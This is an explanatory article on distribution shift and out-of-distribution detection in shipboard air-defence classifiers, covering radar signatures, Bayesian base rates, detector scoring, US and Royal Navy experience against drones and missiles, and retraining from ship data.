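# Distribution shift in naval air-defence classifiers and the detection of unfamiliar threats

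## What a shipboard air-defence classifier does and how its data change

A shipboard air-defence classifier is software that uses measurements from radar and other sensors to sort the airborne objects around a warship into types such as airliner, fighter, drone and anti-ship missile. A machine-learning classifier learns how measurements relate to types from past or simulated examples. The range and frequency of those examples make up its training distribution, and its outputs are trustworthy only to the extent that the data it receives at sea resemble them. A new weapon, an unfamiliar coast or a failing receiver can make the data differ from the training examples. This is called distribution shift, and an input that the training distribution does not cover is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

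People can die when a ship's crew misses a threat or mistakes a harmless aircraft for one. In the late 1980s the crew of the frigate USS Stark failed to recognise an attack by anti-ship missiles, and the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner after mistaking it for a threat. Neither crew used a learned classifier, but they faced the same sorting task. No navy has published a test of how its fielded classifier handles contacts unlike its training data. Outsiders have to rely on reports from ships, laboratory experiments, mathematical results, accident investigations and studies of operators, each of which addresses only part of the question.

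### From detection to threat evaluation

Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, divides a ship's combat system into components that detect, control and engage. Classification belongs to the control part and depends on every step before it. According to *Recognized Air Picture*, a NATO briefing slide, tracking requires detection, and identification requires tracking.

When a small object approaches a destroyer from land, low over the water at 250 knots, the radar first has to separate its echo from clutter, the unwanted reflections from waves, rain, land or birds. *Breaking through the clutter* (Davis, 2025) describes the old difficulty that radar can detect an object but cannot inherently identify it. The system must therefore decide whether an echo is an object or clutter before it can consider the object's type, and according to the NATO slide, the problems with uncrewed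 aircraft begin at this first decision.

Once the radar has several detections, software decides which of them came from the same object and joins them into a track, the running record of that object's position and motion. According to Bath, inaccurate measurements, slow updates, closely spaced objects and unpredictable manoeuvres disrupt this step. Smoothing the track also involves a compromise, because heavier smoothing suppresses more measurement noise but follows sharp turns less well. A classifier that uses the track inherits these errors. If a new drone manoeuvres in ways the tracker's designers did not expect, its speed and height history may look odd as much because of the tracker as because of the drone.

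In Bath's account, a finished track contains the object's motion, its broad class (aircraft, cruise missile, ballistic missile, debris), its particular type (which cruise missile) and, where it applies, its identity as friend or foe. Type doesn't determine identity, since two navies may fly the same helicopter. Combat systems use "doctrine" to help determine identity. Doctrine is a stored set of rules that specifies what further evidence the system needs in the ship's current situation before it can call a contact friendly or hostile.

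The last step, threat evaluation, is to judge how dangerous a contact is to the ship at that moment. Liebhaber and Feher (2002), in *Air Threat Assessment*, studied how US Navy air-defence personnel make this judgement. Their participants drew on 18 cues, but typically used between 6 and 13 for any one aircraft. The six most important were, in order, where the aircraft came from, its reply to an electronic identity query, intelligence reports, altitude, closeness to a commercial air route, and its radar emissions. Liebhaber and Feher turned the findings into a rule-based algorithm that starts from a baseline rating for the presumed kind of aircraft and moves it up or down on a scale from 1 to 7. Near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8. The algorithm's ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants, which is fair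 agreement given that the experts also differed among themselves.

In these ratings, people judged an aircraft less threatening the more closely it behaved as they expected its presumed type to behave, so they rated an airliner as more threatening if it flew unlike one. A learned classifier does not raise its threat rating for unexpected behaviour unless its designers build in that response.

### What the sensors measure

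Radar measures an object's speed, height and course almost at once, but many types of object can share the same values. A contact at 250 knots could be a turboprop, a jet descending to land or a large drone. To tell these apart, engineers look for signatures, which are features of the radar echo, or of the object's own emissions, that depend on how the object is built.

One such signature is the high-resolution range profile, or HRRP. A radar that transmits over a wide band of frequencies can divide a target into thin slices along the line of sight and record how strongly each slice reflects. Slice thickness equals the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth, so a bandwidth of 500 MHz gives slices of 30 cm and spreads a ten-metre aircraft over about 33 of them. The profile changes as the aircraft turns, so a familiar aircraft can look new from an angle missing from the training data.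 A classifier therefore needs examples of each type from many angles.

An approaching object raises the frequency of its radar echo in proportion to its speed (the Doppler effect). Moving parts such as rotor blades add smaller shifts around the main one, and these form the object's micro-Doppler signature. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats using Radars* (2022) cites work that uses micro-Doppler to tell loaded drones from unloaded ones, and other work that separates birds from drones by how they move.

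*Near Out-of-Distribution Detection for Low-Resolution Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures* (Bauw, Velasco-Forero and colleagues, 2022) explains why air-surveillance radars record micro-Doppler poorly. A rotating antenna has to refresh the picture in every direction at regular intervals, so it points at each contact only briefly and collects few pulses, which limits how finely the radar can divide the Doppler spectrum. At long range, the radar must also wait longer for echoes before it sends the next pulse, and the slower pulse rate narrows the span of speeds it can measure without ambiguity.

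To detect targets out to 150 km without confusing the echoes of successive pulses, a radar can send at most 1,000 pulses a second. At 5 GHz, that rate covers a span of speeds only 30 metres per second wide, so the echo from a blade tip moving at 100 metres per second folds back over the rest of the spectrum. If the antenna turns once every four seconds with a beam 1.5 degrees wide, about 17 pulses hit the contact per turn. Bauw and colleagues simulated a 5 GHz radar that sends 50,000 pulses a second and observes each target for 64 bursts of 64 pulses. A non-expert could tell their four simulated types apart by eye. But that pulse rate gives an unambiguous range of only 3 km, so the simulated signatures are probably easier to classify than those from a long-range search radar.

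The phased-array radars of ships with Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence combat system, steer their beams electronically and can stay on a contact of interest. But Bath notes that establishing type and identity generally takes additional sensor resources, and time spent on one track leaves less time to search for others.

Infrared sensors detect heat and give a precise direction, sometimes with an image. A passive infrared sensor cannot measure range by itself, and cloud or spray can hide the target. Electronic support measures (ESM) receivers detect the contact's own radar. According to *Detect to Engage Sequence*, a Navy training text, the equipment compares the intercepted signal with a stored library of radar parameters. This works well for radars in the library but poorly for those that intelligence services have never recorded, and it cannot detect a missile that flies with its radar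 off.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. According to *Radar System Interface*, the ship's interrogator is synchronised with the search radar, and a friendly reply normally appears on the display as a dashed line just beyond the radar blip. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the aircraft may have a broken transponder or none at all, or the fault may be aboard the ship, as it was with the cruiser USS Gettysburg in 2024.

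Some of the best evidence of a contact's identity does not come from sensors. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for combat-system manuals, lists intelligence reports, operational orders and a contact's response to an ordered manoeuvre as sources of identification, along with IFF and ESM. It also requires the manual to tabulate how long each usually takes. A classifier that receives only radar data cannot use the fact that a contact has just obeyed an instruction to turn away.

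### Why a classifier must choose

In statistical terms, a classifier estimates p(type | measurements), the probability of each type given what the sensors measured. It learns this from samples of p(measurements, type), the joint distribution of measurements and types in its training data. Bayes' rule shows what goes into the estimate:

p(type | measurements) = p(measurements | type) × p(type) ÷ p(measurements)

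The first factor on the right is the likelihood, which is how likely a contact of that type is to produce such measurements. The second is the base rate, the share of contacts that belong to the type. The divisor is the sum of likelihood times base rate over all the types on the classifier's list, which makes the resulting probabilities sum to one.

That division forces the classifier to choose among the types it knows. Suppose it knows only airliners and missiles, and each makes up half of its training data. An ordinary missile produces measurements with a likelihood of 0.2 under "missile" and 0.002 under "airliner", so the classifier reports "missile" with 99% probability. Then a contact of an unknown type produces measurements with a likelihood of 0.000000002 under "missile" and a hundredth of that under "airliner". The classifier again reports "missile" with 99% probability, even though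 the second contact is a hundred million times less typical of missiles than the first, because the result depends only on the ratio between the two likelihoods. Most neural networks don't calculate the likelihoods. They produce one number per type and scale the numbers to sum to one, usually with the softmax function, which has the same consequence.

Adding an "unknown" label only partly solves the problem, because the classifier would have to learn that label from examples. Bauw and colleagues point out that anomalies are infinitely diverse, so no collection of examples can represent them all. Open-set recognition, which means classifying known types while rejecting everything else, needs some measure of how well an input fits the training data as a whole.

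Navies also have a reason to avoid the label "unknown". Bath lists completeness of identification among the standard measures of an air picture, and identification is complete when every tracked object has a label other than "unknown". A detector that moved doubtful contacts back to "unknown" would lower that score even when it was right to do so, although it could raise the separate score for accuracy.

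### Four kinds of shift

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each measurement occurs | What a measurement implies about type | A ship moves from the open ocean to a coast where rough seas make helicopter echoes noisier |
| Label shift | The share of each type | The measurements that each type produces | War breaks out, and missiles go from almost none of the contacts to many |
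| New-class shift | The list of types in the air | The behaviour of the known types | An opponent introduces a drone for which the classifier has no label |
| Concept shift | What a measurement implies about type | The look of the measurements | An armed group starts to use a civilian drone model as a weapon |

Real changes mix these kinds of shift. A sensor fault is covariate shift if it only adds noise that leaves the type recognisable. But if the fault adds 10,000 feet to every height, a low-flying missile may appear at an airliner's altitude, so the fault also changes the relation between height and type.

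Some kinds of shift are also harder to detect than others. Under concept shift, the weaponised drone returns exactly the same echo as the civilian version did last year, so a detector that examines only the measurements cannot detect the change. Somebody has to supply intelligence or new rules that reflect the echo's new meaning. Label shift can be hard to detect for a similar reason, since each missile looks like those in the training data and only the number of missiles has changed.

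It is harder to tell a new type from a familiar type seen under new conditions. Both can produce measurements far from anything in the training data, and a detector that scores only this distance will flag both, though they call for different responses. The classifier may still label a known airliner correctly through heavy rain, and a longer look or a second sensor may show whether it has. If the object is a new missile, every label the classifier can give is wrong, and a longer look may only make it more confident in one of them.

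Near-OOD inputs resemble known types, unlike far-OOD inputs. In air surveillance, Bauw and colleagues treat distinguishing one aerial vehicle from another as a near-OOD task and detecting weather clutter as a far-OOD task. As an example of the near kind, they note that two ships with similar hulls and superstructures can return similar echoes even though they carry completely different equipment for different purposes. How unfamiliar an input looks is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A detector may raise an alarm at a harmless aircraft in strange weather and accept a new weapon shaped like an old aircraft.

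### Label shift in numbers

Label shift is the only kind of shift that simple arithmetic can correct, and the correction requires knowing the new base rate. Suppose a missile is 20 times as likely as a non-missile contact to produce the observed measurements. Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the odds, before the measurements, that the contact is a missile.

If 1 contact in 1,000 is a missile, the prior odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by the echo's likelihood ratio of 20 gives odds of 20 to 999, a probability of 20 ÷ 1,019, or about 2%. If 1 contact in 10 is a missile, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the same multiplication gives 20 to 9, a probability of 20 ÷ 29, or about 69%. The echo is identical in both cases, but a commander who would hold fire at 2% might well act at 69%.

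Training data often match neither proportion. An engineer may use equal numbers of missiles and other contacts so that the training set includes enough missiles, and the same evidence then gives a missile probability of 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. On a peacetime patrol, that probability should be 2%. Engineers can correct it by multiplying the classifier's odds by the true prior odds and dividing by the prior odds in the training set. But nobody knows the true prior odds at the start of a war, and they can change within an hour.

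Navies adjust for this in a rougher way. Ozkan, Rowe and colleagues (2005), in *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense*, built a simulated Aegis crew from interviews with five air-defence experts. The crew scores each contact with a weighted sum of six factors, including speed, altitude and closing course, and labels it hostile if the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the declared threat level and is 600 points at White, 500 at Yellow and 450 at Red, so a contact scoring 520 is suspect under White but hostile under Yellow. (The weights also change with the level, so the same contact may score differently at different levels.) Lowering the threshold as the threat level rises agrees with Bayes' rule, since less evidence is needed when attacks are more common. However, the numbers came from expert advice and fleet practice and may not match the real odds. Bath also wrote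 that combat systems held this kind of context as rules and did little to combine it quantitatively with the ship's own sensor data.

### How researchers score a detector

An OOD detector gives every input a strangeness score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. A false alarm occurs when the detector flags an ordinary contact, and a miss occurs when it accepts an OOD contact as ordinary. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Both terms depend only on whether the contact is unfamiliar, so flagging a harmless but novel weather balloon is not a false alarm in this sense, even if the crew sees it as one.

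Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that the detector gives a random OOD input a higher strangeness score than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if four ordinary contacts score 1, 2, 3 and 6 and three OOD contacts score 4, 5 and 7, the OOD contact scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

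FPR95 instead uses a single threshold, set so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, and measures the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at that threshold. FPR stands for "false positive rate", because accepting an input counts as the positive result here. A detector with an FPR95 of 30% flags 5 of every 100 ordinary contacts at this threshold and misses 30 of every 100 OOD contacts. A detector can have a respectable AUROC and a poor FPR95, because AUROC is an average that includes thresholds no crew would tolerate.

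Both measures depend on which OOD inputs the tester picked. Weather clutter makes the test easy, while a new missile that resembles an old one makes it hard. Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD contacts are at sea.

### Where the training examples come from

A navy can fly its own aircraft past its ships and launch target drones built to imitate missiles. The labels from these trials are reliable because the organisers know what they put in the air. However, Ozkan and colleagues note that exercises with real ships, aircraft and weapons are very expensive. The drones also imitate only the missile features their makers knew about.

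Simulation is cheaper and can produce any number of examples, but they vary only in the ways the modellers wrote into it. Bauw and colleagues varied the size and speed of the rotor blades, the speed of the aircraft and the receiver noise, and generated 3,000 signatures for each of four helicopter-like types. They deliberately kept the set that small because, they say, even thousands of relevant, labelled real detections would not be trivial to obtain in the radar industry. Several of the team work for Thales, a large maker of naval radars, so their account carries some weight.

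Intelligence supplies data that trials cannot, such as recorded emissions from foreign radars and estimates of a foreign missile's size and speed. Engineers use these to build models. Combat also provides data. In *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*, Taylor (2026) reports an admiral's account of how combat, starting with the Red Sea engagements, has shortened the U.S. Navy's learning cycles. Labels from combat are less certain than labels from trials because a destroyed object may leave little evidence of what it was.

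Examples of hostile contacts remain scarce. Opponents hide their newest weapons and may reserve some radar modes for war. A missile flies once, and a ship that records it does so from one direction and in one kind of weather. Airliners cross the radar's view every day, so the training data are richest for the contacts that matter least to the ship's survival. When a weapon is used for the first time, the training data contain no real examples of it.

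### What is public about the software aboard ships

Fielded combat systems rely largely on logic that navies and manufacturers do not disclose. Public sources do not show how much of it uses machine learning, though manufacturers' statements suggest that some does. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) claims that Aegis now has built-in machine-learning algorithms. Specialists ashore analyse data downloaded from missions and use the results to update the system's "weights" files, which among other things help the radar to separate true threats from other tracks. The company says this work now takes hours instead of the weeks it took by hand, but gives no accuracy figures. If the claim is true, the training distribution changes with every update, and any OOD detector would need a new threshold each time.

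Thales' *Defeating new Above Water Warfare threats* makes the more modest claim that TACTICOS, the company's combat management system, classifies tracks automatically by their behaviour and keeps the operator involved through pre-defined rulesets and anomaly detection. Thales does not specify whether the anomaly detection is learned or uses hand-written rules. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems describes an AI-based classifier from the radar maker Terma. Terma contrasts the classifier with traditional processing, which it says filters out waves and weather by fixed rules and struggles with drones.

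Other projects were recently at an earlier stage. Defense One's *Navy expands use of AI for target spotting, tracking* (2025) reported plans to test Iris, a target-processing prototype from the company Rebellion Defense, on two US warships in 2026. The chief executive gave the example of a contact that identifies itself as an airliner but is smaller than one and moves very slowly. Simple rules could detect that inconsistency. In December 2025, Davis described machine learning against shipboard radar clutter as a research project with a university. NAVAIR (2026), the command that buys the US Navy's aircraft, was still seeking machine-learning proposals to tell small drones from birds and civilian aircraft within an engagement window of 30 to 90 seconds. For comparison, a Lockheed Martin (2026) press release described a test on an F-35 fighter as the first time a tactical AI model had generated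 an independent combat identification in flight.

In *Aegis Modernization Program*, its report for fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) gives no public verdict on the effectiveness of the Aegis versions it covers. The office classified its assessment of one recent version and had too little data to judge the others, including Baseline 10, the newest. The Navy does not expect to accredit the simulation test bed for Baseline 10 until fiscal year 2028.

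## New threats at sea and what navies changed in response

Warships have faced repeated air attacks in the Red Sea since October 2023 and in the waters around Iran since early 2026. Naval officers have publicly described how those attacks changed and what they did about it. Their accounts are the closest thing outsiders have to a record of distribution shift in naval air defence, although they are about whole ships and crews and rarely mention classifiers.

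### What the Houthis fired

On 19 October 2023 the crew of the destroyer USS Carney shot down three land-attack cruise missiles launched from Yemen by the Houthis, an armed movement that Iran supports. According to C4ISRNET (2024), Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, then commander of the US Navy's surface forces, said that the early attacks consisted of drones and land-attack cruise missiles fired from long distance. By February 2024 the Houthis were also firing anti-ship cruise missiles and, for the first time, anti-ship ballistic missiles. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who had led a carrier strike group in the area, told Janes that the Houthis began firing ballistic missiles at shipping soon after his group arrived. Another officer in the group said he was most surprised by how quickly the Houthis adapted.

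None of these officers gave measured speeds, heights or echo strengths, but the general physics of each weapon still indicates how its track would differ from those a classifier might have been trained on.

A one-way attack drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and crashes into its target. A propeller-driven one might fly at 50 metres per second (about 100 knots), close to the speed of a light aircraft and not far above that of a car on a coastal road. Radars use speed to filter out much of their clutter, so they lose slow targets more easily. A small drone also tends to return a weak echo. Detection range varies with the fourth root of echo strength, so if one target's echo is one-sixteenth as strong as another's, a radar detects it at half the distance.

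For a classifier that already had a "drone" label, the arrival of many such drones was mainly label shift. If its training examples came from larger or faster drones, the new ones might also have been a new class. There may also have been concept shift. An officer quoted by Janes said the Houthis first used simple drones for surveillance and later for one-way attacks. Where they used the same airframe for both, the same echo came to indicate a greater threat.

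Unlike anti-ship missiles, land-attack cruise missiles do not necessarily fly towards the ship. Ozkan and colleagues built a simulated Aegis crew in which a closing course counts towards a hostile label. A missile headed for a city could therefore score lower than one aimed at the ship, even if the captain had orders to stop both.

Anti-ship cruise missiles were the most familiar of the Houthi weapons, since navies have prepared for them for decades. Many fly just above the water to stay below the radar horizon. The distance to that horizon in kilometres is about 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the antenna's height and the missile's height, both in metres. With the antenna at 15 metres and the missile at 5 metres, the horizon is about 25 km away. A missile at 300 metres per second covers that distance in 83 seconds, while a drone at 50 metres per second takes more than eight minutes.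 McLane gave a similar figure for the Red Sea, saying a crew might have only 60 to 90 seconds after a missile's launch to shoot it down. The main change was label shift, because crews now regularly faced a weapon they had mostly met in exercises. Launches from a nearby coast probably added covariate shift, because echoes from land surrounded those from the missile.

Anti-ship ballistic missiles were the least like the threats navies had faced before. A ballistic missile climbs in a high arc and then dives at several times the speed of sound. At 1,500 metres per second, it would cover 90 to 135 km in the 60 to 90 seconds that McLane mentioned. A classifier that had learned about anti-ship missiles only from sea-skimming ones would have associated them with low altitude, but this weapon comes from above. For a classifier with no suitable label, the missile would be a case of new-class shift.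 However, "ballistic missile" is one of the broad classes in Bath's account of a track, and the US Navy had long equipped some Aegis ships to defend against ballistic missiles. On those ships the broad class was familiar, and only the particular weapon, aimed at a moving ship, was new.

Atmospheric conditions also changed the radar measurements. Layers of warm or humid air can bend radar waves along the surface, so that a radar picks up land and ships far beyond its normal horizon while its coverage just above the layer gets worse. According to Fabey's *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations*, Commander Jeremy Robertson, Carney's commanding officer, said that even the difference between morning and evening could affect the performance of Aegis. This is covariate shift, since the same missile can produce different measurements at different times of day,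 and it would have occurred even if the Houthis had not changed their weapons.

### From engagement data to new software

After Carney's first engagement, the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, which develops tactics for the US Navy's surface ships, set up a round-the-clock watch to advise crews. Its commander, Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, described how the centre reviews engagements to a reporter whose account appeared in Navy Times. Each crew sends ashore a "storyboard", its own version of what happened, and the data from its radars, other sensors and combat system. Carney's crew could send some of this in real time, according to Fabey. The centre's specialists then review the material with naval laboratories, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Lockheed Martin, the maker of Aegis. As the attacks became less frequent, the centre replaced the constant watch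 with weekly meetings.

Ships first receive advice on tactics, changes in the opponent's behaviour and better ways to configure their systems. Marks called the Red Sea "probably one of the most difficult areas of the world" for radar because of its atmosphere, so some of the advice covered the basic setup of the ships' SPY radars. Other advice concerned the expected threat. Marks said a crew might concentrate on certain speeds that ships were seeing in the Red Sea, instead of looking for missiles like those that China or Russia might fire.

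Crews who change their radar settings in this way are correcting by hand for a change in the data. A crew that sets its radar to keep slower objects will probably keep more birds and road traffic too. The settings also suit the opponent's current weapons, which can change quickly. The Houthis added two kinds of missile in less than four months.

Software changes take longer. While the tactics specialists advise the crews, the Navy's combat-systems office and Lockheed Martin look for technical fixes to Aegis. A process called Aegis Speed to Capability lets the Navy install small changes without waiting for the next major version. The strike group of the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln tested some of these changes before the Navy sent them to ships in the Middle East. Marks said the changes had brought "a significant increase in capability" and helped ships counter drones, but for security reasons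 he would not describe them.

Aviation Week (2024) reported that, according to Captain Matt Erdner, who managed the Aegis ballistic missile defence programme, fixes had taken between two weeks and three months to reach the fleet. Deployed ships received them first, and engineers later added them to the standard versions of the software. That is quick for a warship, but a three-month fix begun after the first attacks would have arrived in January 2024, when the Houthis had already moved on to other weapons. The first crew to meet a new weapon has perhaps a minute to respond, so it must rely on the software already aboard.

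The specialists also added the new tactics and scenarios from real engagements to crews' pre-deployment training exercises, and they briefed the next ships due to leave. Marks said that these exercises needed only small adjustments and that any changes to existing tactics were "kind of in the margins". Another official told the same conference as McLane that Carney had been ready on the first day. These statements count against any claim that the new threats overwhelmed the ships' defences. The data could still have shifted substantially, because crews and missiles can make up for a classifier that performs worse, and the statements do not show how much the classifier, crews and missiles each contributed.

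### The 2026 war with Iran

The fighting with Iran, which the US military calls Operation Epic Fury, brought the same classes of weapon in larger numbers. During a deployment that ended in November 2026, the destroyer USS Spruance destroyed 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles, according to Naval Today's *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (2026). Another destroyer, USS Frank E. Petersen Jr., warded off scores of Iranian missiles and drones, according to Hlad's *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* (2026).

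Spruance's total of 16 hostile objects in a 12-month deployment is small as a source of training data. Bauw and colleagues considered 3,000 simulated signatures per type a deliberately modest training set. A radar can record many signatures of each object, but those from a single flight add little variety.

Some attacks mixed several kinds of weapon. On 7 May 2026 Iranian forces attacked three US destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz with missiles, drones and small boats, and US Central Command said the ships were unharmed, according to Action News Jax's *USS Mason of Naval Station Mayport safe after taking Iranian assault* (2026). In such an attack, hostile contacts can go from almost none to a majority of all contacts within minutes, too fast for anyone ashore to correct the classifier's base rates.

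In September 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that their ballistic missiles had badly damaged two Aegis destroyers, but Central Command said that a warship had evaded two such attacks and that no Americans were hurt (Naval Today, *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers*, 2026). Neither account describes how the ships' systems classified the missiles.

JINSA's *What the Iran War Shows About the Future of Warfighting*, an analysis from a US think tank, argues that the United States had built its defences to stop supersonic missiles and was poorly equipped against slow, low-flying drones. It says US and partner forces intercepted more than 6,000 Iranian drones, while dozens and perhaps hundreds got through to infrastructure in Arab states. Those figures mostly concern the defence of land targets and do not distinguish drones that nobody recognised from those that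 the defenders recognised but failed to hit.

Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, head of the Navy's combat-systems office, also used counter-drone work as his main example of faster updates. According to Taylor, Dickinson said the Navy identified a gap, experimented, built the fleet's confidence in a solution and then sent it to ships already at sea. Automated tests and virtual copies of the ships' systems helped his office judge when an update was ready. He gave no turnaround time to compare with Erdner's two weeks to three months.

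Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with a stake in how it looks. Officers have reason to praise their crews and protect secrets, Lockheed Martin sells the updates, and each side in a war wants to seem the stronger. It is still good evidence that the threats changed and that the US Navy altered its software in response. Independent reporters heard similar accounts from several officers over more than two years, and some of those officers admitted difficulties. But the number of drones destroyed doesn't show the system's error rate. Calculating that would require the number of hostile contacts the system labelled wrongly and the number of harmless ones it labelled hostile, and the Navy has released neither for these engagements. The public accounts also contain no case in which a machine-learning classifier failed because a contact was unfamiliar. The software changes could have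 been to hand-written rules, radar processing or missile guidance.

### The Royal Navy's trial of Startle and Sycoiea

In May 2021, the Royal Navy publicly tested two decision aids that use machine learning, Startle and Sycoiea, aboard the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster during the NATO exercise Formidable Shield off Scotland and Norway. According to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time*, Startle, supplied by the company Roke, monitors the air picture and gives sailors live recommendations and alerts. Sycoiea, supplied by CGI, then evaluates the threats and recommends a weapon for each. Scientists from the government's defence laboratory, Dstl, led the work and connected both programs to the ships' existing radars and combat management systems.

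The targets included a live supersonic missile. *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (Royal Navy, 2021) claims that Sycoiea lets a team identify incoming missiles and choose a weapon faster than even the most experienced operator. A sailor aboard Lancaster said that he had identified missile threats more quickly than usual and even outwitted the operations room.

Both announcements appeared on 29 May, several days before the exercise ended, so they could not have included its full results. They omit the number of missiles, how long the operators and the software took, and how often each was wrong. The most important omission for distribution shift is whether the software's training data included similar targets. The organisers of an exercise choose the targets and know roughly when they will arrive, so a fast, correct answer may show only that the software works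 on inputs its developers expected. A test of unfamiliar threats would need a target the developers had never seen and enough ordinary traffic to count the false alarms.

Four years later, Dstl was gathering data for the next generation of such systems. In a five-day trial at Portland Harbour, about 200 scientists worked with military personnel, companies and foreign partners to record radar, infrared and visual data from ships, vehicles and aircraft, according to the UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air*. The data was for developing and validating automatic target recognition algorithms. Five days in one English harbour cover little of the range of weather and coastlines a warship meets on a long deployment.

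### Retraining from ship data

The US Navy wants its ships to collect such data all the time. In February 2026 John Phelan, then Secretary of the Navy, announced the Data Edge Collection Kit (DECK), which he said would turn ships into "learning systems, not static platforms", as FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026) reported. Equipment aboard records the ship's sensor data, engineers ashore use the recordings to retrain models, and the Navy sends the new models back to the ship.

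Applied Intuition delivered the first kit in March. Jason Brown, who runs its defence business, compared the idea to driverless cars, whose makers keep collecting data from the road to improve their software. He also called DECK "a relatively nascent program", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026). The comparison is weaker for air defence, because a fleet may meet a given missile only a few times before the opponent replaces it, while cars meet pedestrians every day and pedestrians stay much the same.

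In its press release on the delivery, Applied Intuition (2026) said DECK performed detection and classification in real time. But by October the company was saying that the prototype had collected thousands of hours of camera and sensor data and had not run production AI on the ships, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy fields Applied Intuition AI on 5 Burke destroyers*.

That October the Navy gave the company a production contract to put a successor, the Intelligent Perception System, on five destroyers. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) explains that the system uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify vessels, and warns the crew of any on a dangerous course. Its first use is therefore to help avoid collisions and monitor surface traffic. The announced contract is not for an air-defence classifier, although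 the company says the same computers and data links could later carry other detection models, which might include some for air defence.

MeriTalk's *Navy Strategy Outlines Roadmap to Weaponize Data, AI* describes a June 2026 strategy with a repeating cycle, from collecting sensor data to testing the resulting tools and feeding the lessons back. The Navy aims to demonstrate operational data flowing from deployed units to its central systems by the second quarter of fiscal year 2027, which ends in March 2027. A Navy team working on target recognition expects to need a fleet of models and a registry of which one to use in each environment, according to GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’*. Somebody would still have to notice that the environment had changed before switching to the right model.

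A ship also cannot send everything it records. The Vanguard USA reports that, under the new contract, ships are to send useful clips ashore when bandwidth and security allow. If the software picks clips on which its own model is uncertain, it will leave out those the model misclassified with high confidence. A new missile that the model classifies as an airliner with high confidence could then be missing from the next training set.

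### When the labels are wrong

Retraining helps only if the new examples are labelled correctly, and the correct labels are often uncertain after combat. When the crew of the USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter in 2024, the mistake was clear at once because the aircraft had a crew and belonged to the same navy. If a crew shoots down a harmless drone that it took for an armed one, perhaps nobody will ever report the error. Labels are also uncertain for contacts that crews decide not to engage, since many fly out of range.

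A few wrong labels reduce a classifier's accuracy most for rare types. Suppose ships record a new missile ten times, and analysts label six of the records correctly and four as "drone". A classifier that fits these records closely will give later missiles with the same measurements only about a 60% probability of being the new type. Four wrong labels among 10,000 airliner records would lower the probability for an airliner by only 0.04 percentage points.

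The errors can also reinforce themselves. If a classifier gives an unfamiliar missile a 60% probability of being an airliner, and the software stores that record with the label "airliner", the next version will be trained on the label as if it were certain. It will then probably be more confident that the same kind of missile is an airliner. An OOD detector trained on the same data would be less likely to flag the missile, because its measurements would now be part of the training distribution, so the crew might get no warning that the label could be wrong.

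Analysts can reduce this risk by labelling a doubtful contact "unknown" until independent evidence, such as wreckage or intelligence about the launch, confirms its type. They can also test each new model on a fixed set of well-identified contacts before it goes to sea. The US Navy's method in the Red Sea offered some protection, because people from several organisations compared each crew's account with the recorded data. Applied Intuition advertises updates "with minimal sailor intervention", in which data is sorted and models are retrained ashore, so much would depend on how carefully the people there check the labels. Careful checking would take longest for a new weapon, when deployed crews most need the update.

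## How detection and uncertainty methods score an input

A neural-network classifier turns a contact's measurements into a label in stages. The early layers produce features, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that the network has learned to use to tell types apart. The last layer combines the features into one number per type, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. An OOD detector can calculate its strangeness score from the probabilities, the logits or the features, or from a separate model of the data. According to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), most practitioners use "post-hoc" detectors, which they add to a finished classifier, because changing how a large network is trained is usually not feasible.

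### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the type that the classifier prefers. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed flagging inputs for which it is low. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their work with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". If z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits, the score is

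maximum softmax probability = exp(largest z) ÷ [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …]

This score needs no training beyond the classifier's own. It depends on how far the largest logit exceeds the others, so a contact that looks equally like a missile and an airliner is scored as unfamiliar. The percentage itself is a poor guide, because the exponential function grows so fast that a logit 5 higher than a single alternative gives 99.3%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. They still found that unfamiliar inputs tended to get lower probabilities than correctly classified ones, so the score can still be useful for ranking inputs.

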